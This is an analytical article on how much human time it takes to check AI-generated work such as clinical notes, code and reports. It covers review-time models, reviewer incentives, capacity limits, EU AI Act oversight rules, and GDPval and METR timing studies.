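# The Human Cost of Verifying AI-Generated Work in High-Stakes Fields

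## What is being measured when people check AI-generated work?

Human verification of AI-generated work is the checking a person does before the work takes effect. For example, a doctor reads a note that software drafted during an appointment before signing it, and a programmer reads a proposed change to a software project (a pull request) before merging it. Patent examiners, courts, journal referees and security engineers likewise check the applications, filings, manuscripts and vulnerability reports they receive from outside. A piece of work is a candidate output until someone decides whether to let it take effect. Acceptance is the decision to let it take effect, such as a signature, a merge or a grant.

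Checking has always taken work, but AI has changed how much it takes relative to writing. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to keep many unreliable ones out of the literature, and that AI has removed much of that labour without making papers comparably easier to check. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report a similar change in offices, as described by an industry panel. One employee generates a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. By their account, the writer once did about 80% of the work on a report and the reviewer 20%, and those shares have now swapped. These figures are impressions from a discussion, not measurements.

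### Which fields are high-stakes, and why a person has to check

A field is high-stakes when a mistake can do severe or irreversible harm and a named person has to answer for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, calls this harm "high loss" and includes indirect harm. Peer review is high-stakes if indirect harm counts. In 2020, for example, the World Health Organization temporarily stopped testing hydroxychloroquine in a large trial because of a paper, since retracted, whose data nobody could verify. Much business software is not high-stakes, because a fault in something like an internal sales dashboard annoys people until somebody fixes it. The distinction matters here because the best measurements of review come from software firms.

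The main reason to have a person check the final work is accountability. An AI system is legally property, as Tate and Yang point out, and cannot owe anyone a duty, so the organisation or professional who uses it carries the blame. A person is also needed in practice because a program can verify a formal proof, but no mechanical test can establish that a clinical note matches what the patient meant.

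Naito objects to having a second AI system do the checking. That system is also probabilistic, so someone would have to verify it too, and a person who relies on it to approve work certifies something that no accountable reviewer has examined. This objection concerns responsibility more than accuracy, since an AI checker might still catch errors that a tired human misses. Others would accept a nominal human check wherever the model errs less often than people do. Naito replies that society's tolerance in these fields depends on the absolute number of serious failures, which rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether the human check would have stopped those failures.

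### One note, from the consultation to the medical record

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts a summary note. Using one takes human time before any draft exists. The doctor explains the software to the patient, and *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) reports, from Australasian guidance, that some practitioners speak more slowly and clearly so that the software will catch their words. In other kinds of work, people spend this time writing the prompt and waiting for the answer.

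The draft then sits until the doctor gets to it. Her work has three parts in Naito's scheme. She first works out whether each passage is a reported fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different test. Naito calls this triage, though it has nothing to do with urgency here. She then carries out the test, which Naito calls judgment. Atiku lists errors that health authorities warn about, including invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps, "mediation" in place of "medication", and "does" where the patient said "does not". The last of these produces a fluent sentence, so the doctor can catch it only by comparing the draft with the consultation.

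Naito uses "response" to mean whatever the institution must do once the reviewer has reached a view. For a faulty note, the response is correction. In other cases it can be much larger, and good outputs require a response too. For example, after a correct report of a security flaw, somebody still has to write a patch.

Atiku read 74 official documents bearing on AI scribes, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. Atiku found broad agreement in those 13 that the text remains a draft until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it. Ontario's privacy commissioner also wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure. Few of the authorities explain how long a careful review should take, or whether the doctor should compare the draft with her memory, the transcript or the recording. A review can therefore be anything from a glance at the draft to a replay of the full recording.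 Because Atiku studied only documents, the finding shows what the rules leave open but not how doctors review drafts in practice.

The human time spent on a note includes work done after it is signed. A specialist or pharmacist who later relies on the note may check parts of it again, and whoever discovers a leftover error has to trace and undo its effects. Ma describes the same thing for scientific papers. A careful reader must find the central claims and the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. Prose records little of that structure, so every later reader who wants to rely on the paper has to reconstruct it again.

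### A thousand drafts

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 AI drafts, 100 of them defective. They spend 6 minutes reviewing each draft, catch 80 of the defects, spend 30 minutes correcting each one they catch, and never reject a sound draft. Review takes 6,000 minutes and correction takes 2,400, for a total of 8,400 minutes. The reviewers end up accepting all 1,000 drafts. Of these, 900 were sound from the start, 80 were repaired, and 20 are still defective. If the repairs hold, the process yields 980 sound outputs, at an average of about 8.6 minutes of work per sound output.

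The 6 minutes are the review time, which is the time a person spends working on the check of one candidate output. Waiting time is separate and can be far longer. Review capacity is the reviewer time available per period at the depth the work requires, in this case 35 hours a week. In that time, one reviewer clears 250 drafts, corrections included. The backlog is the work waiting for review. If it already holds 500 drafts, a new one waits about two weeks for its 6-minute review. In general, the average wait equals the number of waiting items divided by the rate at which reviewers clear them (Little's law). The term "backlog" also covers confirmed findings that nobody has acted on yet, such as known security flaws without a patch.

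Review coverage is the share of candidate outputs that a person examines before acceptance, here 100%. If the reviewers examined a random half of the drafts with the same care and accepted the rest unchecked, they would catch 40 defects and accept 60. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect coverage to fall. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying it rises, because experts are scarce and the consequences of an error take time to appear. The model predicts that organisations then gain by releasing unchecked work, but this is a theoretical result and does not measure how many already do so.

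Accepting a defective output is a false acceptance. In the example, 20 of the 100 defective drafts were accepted, so the miss rate is 20%. Those 20 are among 1,000 accepted outputs, so the residual error rate is 2%. The residual error rate describes what users receive, which depends as much on how many defects the model produced as on the checking that the miss rate describes.

Confusing the two hides changes in both. Suppose a better model halves the defects to 50, and the reviewers, who now seldom find anything wrong, relax and miss 40% of them. Twenty defective outputs still get through, so the residual error rate is still 2%. A manager who watched only that figure would see no change, although the number of defects has halved and the reviewers' miss rate has doubled. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical paper on the limits of AI-driven discovery, keeps the quantities apart for this reason. It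 treats the checker's chance of accepting an invalid candidate as a parameter and calculates the make-up of the accepted set in a further step.

A reviewer's log contains the 80 corrections but neither percentage, and, as Naito observes, institutions can respond only to the errors they see. If the number of corrections falls each month, the model may be getting better or the reviewer lazier, and the log alone can't distinguish the two. That requires checking the finished work again. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls for a blind independent audit of final deliverables, including comparable work done without AI. Naito suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

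Now vary the example.

| Case | Total minutes | Sound outputs | Minutes per sound output | Miss rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,400 | 980 | 8.6 | 20% | 2% |
| Half as many defects | 7,200 | 990 | 7.3 | 20% | 1% |
| Half the review time, same share caught | 5,400 | 980 | 5.5 | 20% | 2% |
| Half the review time, only half caught | 4,500 | 950 | 4.7 | 50% | 5% |

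Halving the defect rate cuts the time per sound output from about 8.6 minutes to 7.3. Halving review time cuts it to 5.5, provided that reviewers still catch 80% of the defects. Halving review time saves more because reviewers spend 6 minutes on every draft and spend another 30 only when they catch a defect to correct. Even with a flawless model, they would spend 6 minutes per draft if they kept reading everything. Halving the defect rate also lowers the residual error rate to 1%, which faster review does not. The ranking depends on how long corrections take. If each took two hours, halving the defect rate would bring the time per sound output to 10.9 minutes, and halving review time would bring it only to 12.9.

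Time per generated output is simpler to report, but it is misleading when reviewers reject many outputs. In the original case the difference is small (8.4 minutes against 8.6). Suppose, however, that reviewers spend 6 minutes on each of 1,000 incoming vulnerability reports, of which 50 are genuine, and sort them all correctly. They spend 120 minutes per genuine report. If the number of false reports doubles and the number of genuine ones stays at 50, the time per genuine report rises to 234 minutes, while the time per report is still 6 minutes.

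Time per sound output also has a weakness, because it leaves out the consequences of accepted defects. In the last row of the table, hasty reviewers have the lowest time, 4.7 minutes, but somebody else has to deal with the 50 defects they accept. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst does better, but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to find.

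Lijo's remedy is to report time and errors side by side, along with the break-even defect cost, which is the time later lost to each extra accepted error that would cancel out the time saved by AI assistance. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, the saving disappears once each defect takes 600 minutes to deal with. Compared with the original case, the hasty reviewers save 3,900 minutes and accept 30 more defects, so they save time overall only if each defect takes less than 130 minutes to deal with. A typing error in a memo probably takes less than that, but a wrong dose in a medical record may well take more, and minutes are a poor unit for that kind of harm.

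### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

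The article requires measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but sets no minimum review time, level of coverage or maximum miss rate. It requires a check of each result only for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Even this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the wording on automation bias for concentrating on providers and doing too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. The criticism fits the scribe example well, since the clinic, not the software company, decides how many minutes a doctor has between patients.

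"High-risk" in the EU AI Act is a legal category that only partly overlaps with high-stakes work. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. These examples do not include research papers or vulnerability reports. The Commission's draft guidelines, not yet final in November 2026, treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a company cannot get a system classed lower by adding a reviewer.

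None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due on 2 August 2026, according to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The new dates will apply even if the remaining standards are not ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless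 their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

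## How much checking is worthwhile, and when does review capacity run out?

When a better AI model halved the number of defects, the reviewers described earlier, who received 1,000 drafts, relaxed, and 20 defective drafts still got through. Relaxing can be sensible, even if it looks like a lapse, because a minute of checking finds fewer defects when there are fewer to find. Lijo works out how long a reviewer should spend on a single draft, and Naito works out when an institution's reviewers can no longer keep up. Both papers are theoretical. Lijo's is a single-author preprint from October 2026 with no data on human reviewers, and Naito's relies on assumed growth rates.

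### One draft, minute by minute

Lijo treats checking as a search, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains a defect and the reviewer looks steadily without knowing where it is. If finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each further five minutes finds 63% of the remaining defects, so each minute finds fewer than the one before.

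Whether another minute of checking is worthwhile also depends on the share of drafts that are defective (q), the minutes needed to correct a defect (R), and the minutes someone later loses to a defect the reviewer missed (c). Catching a defect saves c − R minutes. In Lijo's example, R is 10 and c is 600, so each catch saves 590 minutes.

At the start, a minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of roughly q/κ, and so saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking pays only if that is more than the minute it takes, which means that q must be above

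q† = κ/(c − R).

Here q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, the reviewer does better to accept them unread. Otherwise she should check until another minute would save only a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected defect is q × exp(−V/κ), and she should stop when this has fallen to q†. Solving for V gives the best review time:

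V* = κ ln(q/q†).

At an error rate of 10%, q is 11.8 times q†. The natural logarithm of 11.8 is 2.47, so the best review time is five times that, or 12.3 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, q is only 1.18 times q†, and the best review time is about 50 seconds.

| Defective drafts | Best review time | Miss rate | Residual error rate | Average minutes per draft, later costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
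| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

Review is very valuable at a 10% error rate, since an unchecked draft would lose 60 minutes on average. At 1%, an unchecked draft loses 6 minutes on average, and the best possible check saves about four seconds overall.

An AI model that makes a tenth as many errors saves 11.5 minutes of review per draft, but the accepted work is no cleaner, as the fourth column shows. In 1,000 drafts, the reviewer catches about 91 of the weaker model's 100 defects and one or two of the better model's 10, so between eight and nine get through with either model. This is because she stops checking at the same level of remaining risk in both cases, and the better model's drafts start closer to that level. The residual error rate improves only when the AI's error rate drops below q†, where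 she stops checking altogether.

This differs from the earlier table, where halving the defects also halved the residual error rate because the miss rate stayed at 20%. A better AI model therefore reduces errors in accepted work if reviewers keep checking as hard as before, but mostly saves time if they adjust their effort to the risk.

How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss from a missed defect is only 60 minutes, q† rises to 10%, and a reviewer facing a 10% error rate gains nothing by checking. If the loss is 6,000 minutes, she should spend about 24 minutes on each draft at that same error rate, which cuts the residual error rate to 0.08%. At these higher stakes, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves 11.5 minutes of review per draft, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves another 11.5, although the second gain looks ten times smaller on a leaderboard.

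While reviewers are still checking, a shorter search lowers the residual error rate, but a better AI model does not. With c back at 600 and κ cut from 5 minutes to 2.5, the residual error rate halves to 0.42%. The best review time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 at a 10% error rate, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 at a 1% error rate, where checking was barely worthwhile with the longer search.

### Trusting the AI too much

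The reviewer has to guess q, and a wrong guess can waste more time than it saves. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective but she believes only 1% are. She spends 50 seconds on each instead of 12.3 minutes. Counting the corrections she no longer makes, she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But the residual error rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, and the extra defects later take up about 46 minutes of other people's time per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

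Lijo's general formula for the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which she underestimates the error rate. It holds as long as she still checks something. Overestimating the error rate causes a much smaller loss. A reviewer who believes that 10% of drafts are defective when the true figure is 1% wastes time but catches more defects, so her net loss is only 7 minutes.

The break-even defect cost expresses the same trade-off without any theory of how people search. The over-trusting reviewer saves about 12.3 minutes per draft and accepts 0.076 more defective outputs per draft, so her break-even cost is 12.3 ÷ 0.076, or about 161 minutes. Here each missed defect loses 600 minutes, so the extra defects outweigh the time she saves. When AI assistance makes work slower but reduces defects, it is worthwhile if the defect cost is above the break-even figure. Health economists use the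 same kind of ratio to compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it brings. The ratio is unstable when the two ways of working produce almost the same number of defects, because one more error found in the audit can then change it a lot.

### When can checking stop?

By Lijo's reasoning, an organisation may stop checking once the AI's error rate is below q†, but it has to audit drafts to know that it is. If the true error rate were exactly q†, the chance of finding no defects in k drafts would be (1 − q†)^k, which falls below 5% when k is about 3/q†. In the example, the organisation needs 352 audited drafts without a defect before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that checking is no longer worthwhile. If a missed defect loses 6,000 minutes, it needs about 3,600.

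The rule is strict, because an AI model whose true error rate is half of q† would get through 352 audits without a defect only about 22% of the time, even though its work should go unchecked. The rule also assumes that auditors catch every defect. If they miss a fifth of them, the organisation needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. The result applies only to the kind of task audited, and the count would presumably have to restart for a new version of the AI model.

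### How much depends on the assumptions?

The exponential formula describes somebody who searches at random and never finishes. A doctor checking a two-page note against a full transcript can finish, because she can compare every line, but one relying only on memory may never discover that "does" should have been "does not", however long she looks. When Lijo replaces the exponential curve with two other shapes, the logarithmic rule for review time fails and the residual error rate no longer stays constant, but the finding about over-trust still holds. For any detection curve, a reviewer who believes errors are rarer never has reason to check for longer, so she is at least as fast and lets through at least as many defects.

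The calculation also assumes that the reviewer reads for a fixed time, even after she finds a defect. If she stops at the first one instead, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better: the residual error rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are. This version still assumes that no draft has more than one defect that matters. If a draft has several, stopping at the first leaves the others uncorrected.

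The assumption of perfect repair matters more. If one correction in ten leaves a defect behind and review times stay the same, the residual error rate at a 10% error rate doubles to about 1.8%, because reviewers correct so many drafts. At a 1% error rate, it rises only from 0.85% to 0.86%. With imperfect repair, a better AI model does leave fewer errors in the accepted work, so the surprising result disappears.

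Lijo has tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers but not on people. Applying it to a clinic requires knowing how long doctors take to find errors in notes and how much harm a missed error does, and the paper measures neither. The 12.3 minutes is an illustration, and the theory is most useful for showing whether each change raises or lowers review time and errors.

### Paying people to stay alert

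Lijo's reviewer treats later costs as her own. In practice, those costs usually fall on someone else, such as a patient or client, so employers have to give reviewers a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that doing so becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose twelve minutes of careful checking catches nine defects in ten, and the employer, who cannot see how hard the reviewer works, pays her a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If 10% of drafts are defective, careful checking changes the result for only 9 drafts in 100, so the bonus must equal at least 12/0.09, or about 133 minutes' pay, to justify her effort. If 1% are defective, it must equal at least 1,333 minutes' pay. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every draft, including all those that were correct before she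 checked them.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/q. For more elaborate schemes that still reward only accuracy, the proven minimum cost grows more slowly but has no upper limit. The proof covers random spot checks and payments for agreeing with other reviewers.

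Cachon describes the same worry in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, saying the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-generated summary of the research, a rational firm might delay adopting the better tool, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable tool that keeps its staff attentive.

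The paradox depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that an employer can reward reviewers but never fine them. A fine of 133 minutes' pay for each defective output accepted would give the reviewer in the example the same incentive as the bonus. A careful reviewer would pay it on only one draft in a hundred, or an average of 1.3 minutes' pay per draft. Professional liability works somewhat like such a fine, but it motivates checking only if someone later discovers the error and traces it to the reviewer. At a 1% error rate, the fine would also have to be ten times larger.

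Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer plants an error in 5% of drafts and pays a bonus only for catching those errors, 267 minutes' pay per catch is enough. That averages 12 minutes' pay per draft, however accurate the AI is. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

The paradox is consistent with Lijo's result, in which the reviewer checks less as errors become rarer. The cost rises if the employer wants the same amount of checking however rare errors become. The paradox therefore applies most directly where a rule or professional duty requires an equally careful check of every output.

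### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Even a perfectly motivated reviewer has limited hours. In Naito's account, review remains substantive only while

items per period × review time per item ≤ review capacity.

Take an institution with 40 reviewers who can each clear 250 drafts a week, or 10,000 in all. If 5,000 drafts arrive each week, it is using half its capacity. Now let the workload grow by 30% a year while the staff stays the same. Capacity runs out when 1.3 to the power t equals 2, so

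t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

If the institution doubles its staff to 80 reviewers, capacity lasts 5.3 years. The second 40 reviewers add only 2.6 years, because the workload doubles in that time. Doubling the staff of an institution with 4,000 reviewers would also add only 2.6 years.

Naito also allows capacity to grow by a fixed amount each year. Let g be the yearly growth of the workload, S the ratio of capacity to workload at the start, and a the yearly addition to capacity as a share of its initial level. Capacity then runs out when

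(1 + g)^t = S(1 + at).

The left side grows exponentially and the right side only linearly, so if S is above 1 and the workload keeps growing, the left side will eventually exceed the right. In the example, hiring four more reviewers each year (a = 0.1) delays that point from 2.6 years to 3.9.

One-off cuts in workload have limited value for the same reason. At 30% growth, even a permanent 95% cut is offset after 11.4 years. Slowing growth to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to 5 and makes every later increase in capacity last longer too. Naito therefore argues for limiting the growth of submissions, for example with caps, instead of relying on hiring.

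Once the workload exceeds capacity, the institution can keep reviewing properly and let the queue grow. If 11,000 drafts arrive each week and reviewers clear 10,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a week, and by the end of a year a new draft waits over five weeks. Reviewers can instead spend less time on each item, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Naito cites evidence from patent examination that when promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average.

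### Would better AI solve the capacity problem?

Lijo's example suggests that lowering the error rate would greatly increase review capacity. When the rate falls from 10% to 1%, review and correction time drops from 13.3 minutes per draft to 0.8. The same staff can then handle about 16 times as many drafts, enough to absorb ten and a half years of 30% annual growth. But the residual error rate stays at 0.85%, so they would also accept about 16 times as many defective drafts.

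Naito doubts that time per item would fall so far. Greater accuracy makes it easier to judge whether a statement is right, but the reviewer must still work out what kind of statement it is, and the institution must still act on good outputs. If that work takes two minutes per draft however accurate the AI is, the improvement delays the point at which review capacity runs out by 6.4 years instead of 10.5. Naito also warns that people disproportionately miss rare errors, so a reviewer may need more effort to catch the few that remain.

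The weakest part of Naito's argument is the assumption that review capacity grows by a fixed amount each year. If it grew by 20% a year instead, the institution in the example would run out of capacity after 8.7 years, and at 30% it would never run out. The number of trained reviewers is unlikely to grow that fast. Better tools might raise each reviewer's output year after year, although Naito expects them to help only by a limited factor.

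The growth rates are also guesses. Naito's simulation assumes volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and time per item by 10% to 40%. The range for volume comes partly from a study of preprint authors, whose output rose by 23.7% to 89.3% when they adopted language models. No direct evidence supports the range for time per item. In the simulation, institutions start at between 10% and 50% of capacity, and with ordinary hiring and training, the typical one runs out in year 5.

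That was a single jump per author. If every author made the largest jump once and output then levelled off, an institution using half its capacity would reach about 95% of it and stay there. The conclusion that human review has a finite lifetime depends on output continuing to grow, and nobody knows how long it will. In mathematics, output was still growing in 2026. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv from January to August were 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025. However, preprints do not need the accountable review that Naito is concerned with.

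The argument is strongest where anyone can submit documents, as in patent offices, courts and journals. The volume of a hospital's clinical notes depends on how many patients it treats, which it can plan for, and Naito accepts that hiring and training may keep pace there.

### When reviewers can check only some of the claims

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, apply a similar ratio to scientific claims. They define verification pressure as

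claims per period × cost of checking one claim ÷ checking capacity.

The measure of checking effort accounts for how decisive a check is. A mathematical proof may take experts months to check, but the result usually settles the matter. A check that takes ten hours and is only half as decisive counts as twenty hours.

When verification pressure is 1 or less, referees can verify every claim. At a pressure of 2 they can verify half the claims, and at 4 a quarter. They judge the rest by signs that are easier to assess, such as benchmark scores, formal compliance or the appearance of technical depth. You and colleagues calculate that if the error in these signs varies as much as the papers' true value does, the correlation between referees' scores and true value is 0.89 at a pressure of 2 and 0.80 at 4.

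These figures are probably too favourable, because the formula spreads the error over every paper. If referees instead verify some papers fully and guess at the others, as You and colleagues describe, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.76, though the direction of the result is the same.

Authors may respond to this by shifting effort from sound work to surface appeal. In the same theory, surface appeal raises an author's score only when nobody verifies the claim. Suppose that, on unverified claims, a unit of effort spent on surface appeal raises the score one and a half times as much as the most productive unit spent on sound work. Once referees verify fewer than a third of claims, which happens at a pressure above 3, an author who cares only about the score does best to put all effort into surface appeal. A journal's good reputation doesn't prevent this, because it reflects the years when referees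 could keep up.

Real authors also care about being right and fear being exposed later, so a complete collapse of effort is an extreme case. The paper has no data on how close any journal is to it. Even a partial drop in effort would make things worse for reviewers in a way that Naito's equation leaves out, because it would change the quality of submissions as well as their number.

*NOVA* shows that if checkers accept a fixed share of invalid candidates, the invalid ones they accept can outnumber the genuine ones as genuine candidates become rare. Suppose referees accept every sound paper and 2% of unsound ones. If 50 papers in 1,000 are sound, they accept those 50 and 19 unsound ones. If only 10 are sound, the same referees accept those 10 and about 20 unsound ones.

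## Is checking an AI draft quicker than doing the work yourself?

Lijo and Naito both start their calculations from a finished AI draft. An organisation deciding whether to use AI at all first needs to know whether prompting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the work by hand. Published results disagree, and some are not based on measured time. One study of emergency-department notes reported a 41% time saving, but it did not time anyone and calculated checking time from typical reading speeds.

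### 404 minutes to do a task, 109 to review a draft

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Its public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, each with an expert's finished work for comparison. In one task, an accountant prepares the profit-and-loss report for a music tour. An expert takes 404 minutes per task on average, and another expert takes 109 minutes to assess an AI draft. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the paper, writes its draft in about four and a half minutes.

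Suppose an expert asks for a draft, reviews it, accepts it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task herself. Her average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the AI takes, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the share of drafts she accepts. Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work to the expert's, which was 39% for GPT-5. That gives

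4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes her 1.12 times as fast as an expert without AI. If she keeps requesting new drafts until one passes, she reviews 2.6 drafts on average and needs 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

Even if every draft passed, she would spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. Lijo points out that the speedup would then be at most 3.56 times, or 3.7 if drafts appeared instantly, because the part of a job that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain.

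| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's work | Speedup, AI's time only | Speedup, one draft, then redo if it fails | Speedup, new drafts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produces drafts faster than any other model in the table, but it is the only one that makes the expert slower. If she keeps trying until GPT-4o produces a usable draft, she takes more than twice as long as she would alone, because she spends 109 minutes reviewing each of the seven drafts that fail before one passes. With these review times, an AI model saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts pass (113.5 ÷ 404), and o4-mini is barely above that threshold.

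Redoing failed drafts takes up 246 of the 360 minutes with GPT-5, so a better model would at first save more time than faster review. If 80% of drafts passed, the speedup would be 2.1 times, and review would take up more than half of the total time.

In its announcement of GDPval, which Lijo quotes, OpenAI described AI as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". That is close to the figures in the column that counts only the AI's time. It leaves out the time an expert spends checking the draft and, if the draft isn't good enough, doing the task herself. Counting both also reduces GPT-5's cost advantage from 474 times to between 1.18 and 1.63 times.

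### How reliable are the two averages?

Neither average comes from experts working with AI. The 404 minutes is an average of experts' estimates of how long the tasks take, which other experts checked. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. With that figure, the ceiling on the speedup rises to about 5 times, and GPT-5's one-draft speedup rises to 1.24 times.

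The 109 minutes is how long graders took the first time they judged a task. They were ranking two or more pieces of work and writing out their reasons, which probably takes longer than checking a single draft. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect reviewers to get quicker as they become familiar with a task, and later drafts to improve as the expert adjusts the prompt. But graders don't have to sign the work or answer for it afterwards.

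The comparison also disadvantages AI because it includes no review of the expert's own work. If a colleague spent 109 minutes checking that work too, the one-draft speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

A draft that loses to an expert's work may not need redoing. Other experts rated the losing GPT-5 drafts, most often as "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid that share of the losing drafts and accepted the rest, she would work roughly 2.2 times as fast as without AI, but she would hand over weaker work. Lijo therefore puts the true speedup between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much work a losing draft takes to fix.

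The estimate simplifies in two ways that favor AI. It multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but AI drafts win most often on tasks that take less than two hours, so accepted drafts tend to save less than 404 minutes each. It also assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad draft. Raters judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis, and the harm from one such draft could outweigh the time saved on many others.

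### Experts working with AI on the same tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using recorded times for experts who did the GDPval tasks with and without AI. The assisted experts used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window. Their recorded time includes writing prompts, waiting for answers, and reviewing and correcting them. The assisted experts took about 23% less time when occupations are weighted by economic importance.

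The 23% falls within the range for GPT-5, although the assisted experts had much newer models. But GDPval assumes that an expert either accepts a draft or discards it, while a real expert can keep the good parts and fix the rest. Different people also did the assisted and unassisted work, so some of the 23% may reflect differences between the two groups.

The assisted work also seems to have been better. GLM 5.2, a freely available model that did the tasks on its own, matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The AI judge that made these comparisons agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 sampled cases, so the quality result is less certain than the timing result.

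Like OpenAI's claim, the paper's main estimate leaves out the time experts spend reviewing drafts. Zeinali and colleagues calculate that GLM 5.2 saves 1.64 expert hours per task, but they subtract only the AI's running time from the expert's and leave review time to future studies. If an expert spent GDPval's 109 minutes (1.8 hours) reviewing each draft, the saving would disappear.

### METR's trials with software developers

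METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature), each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Their estimates of how AI affected their speed were also off by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

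Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data. That figure is for a typical issue. Measured by total hours, the slowdown was 24%, because times varied more with AI. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but a method better suited to so few developers gives an interval that just includes zero. Because nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, the share of issues on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

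After review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per issue making the changes reviewers asked for if they had used AI, and 9.7 minutes if they had not. Lijo reports these averages for 230 issues, and the difference of about five minutes could be due to chance. The time spent on these changes is still worth measuring, because timing only the work before the first submission would miss it.

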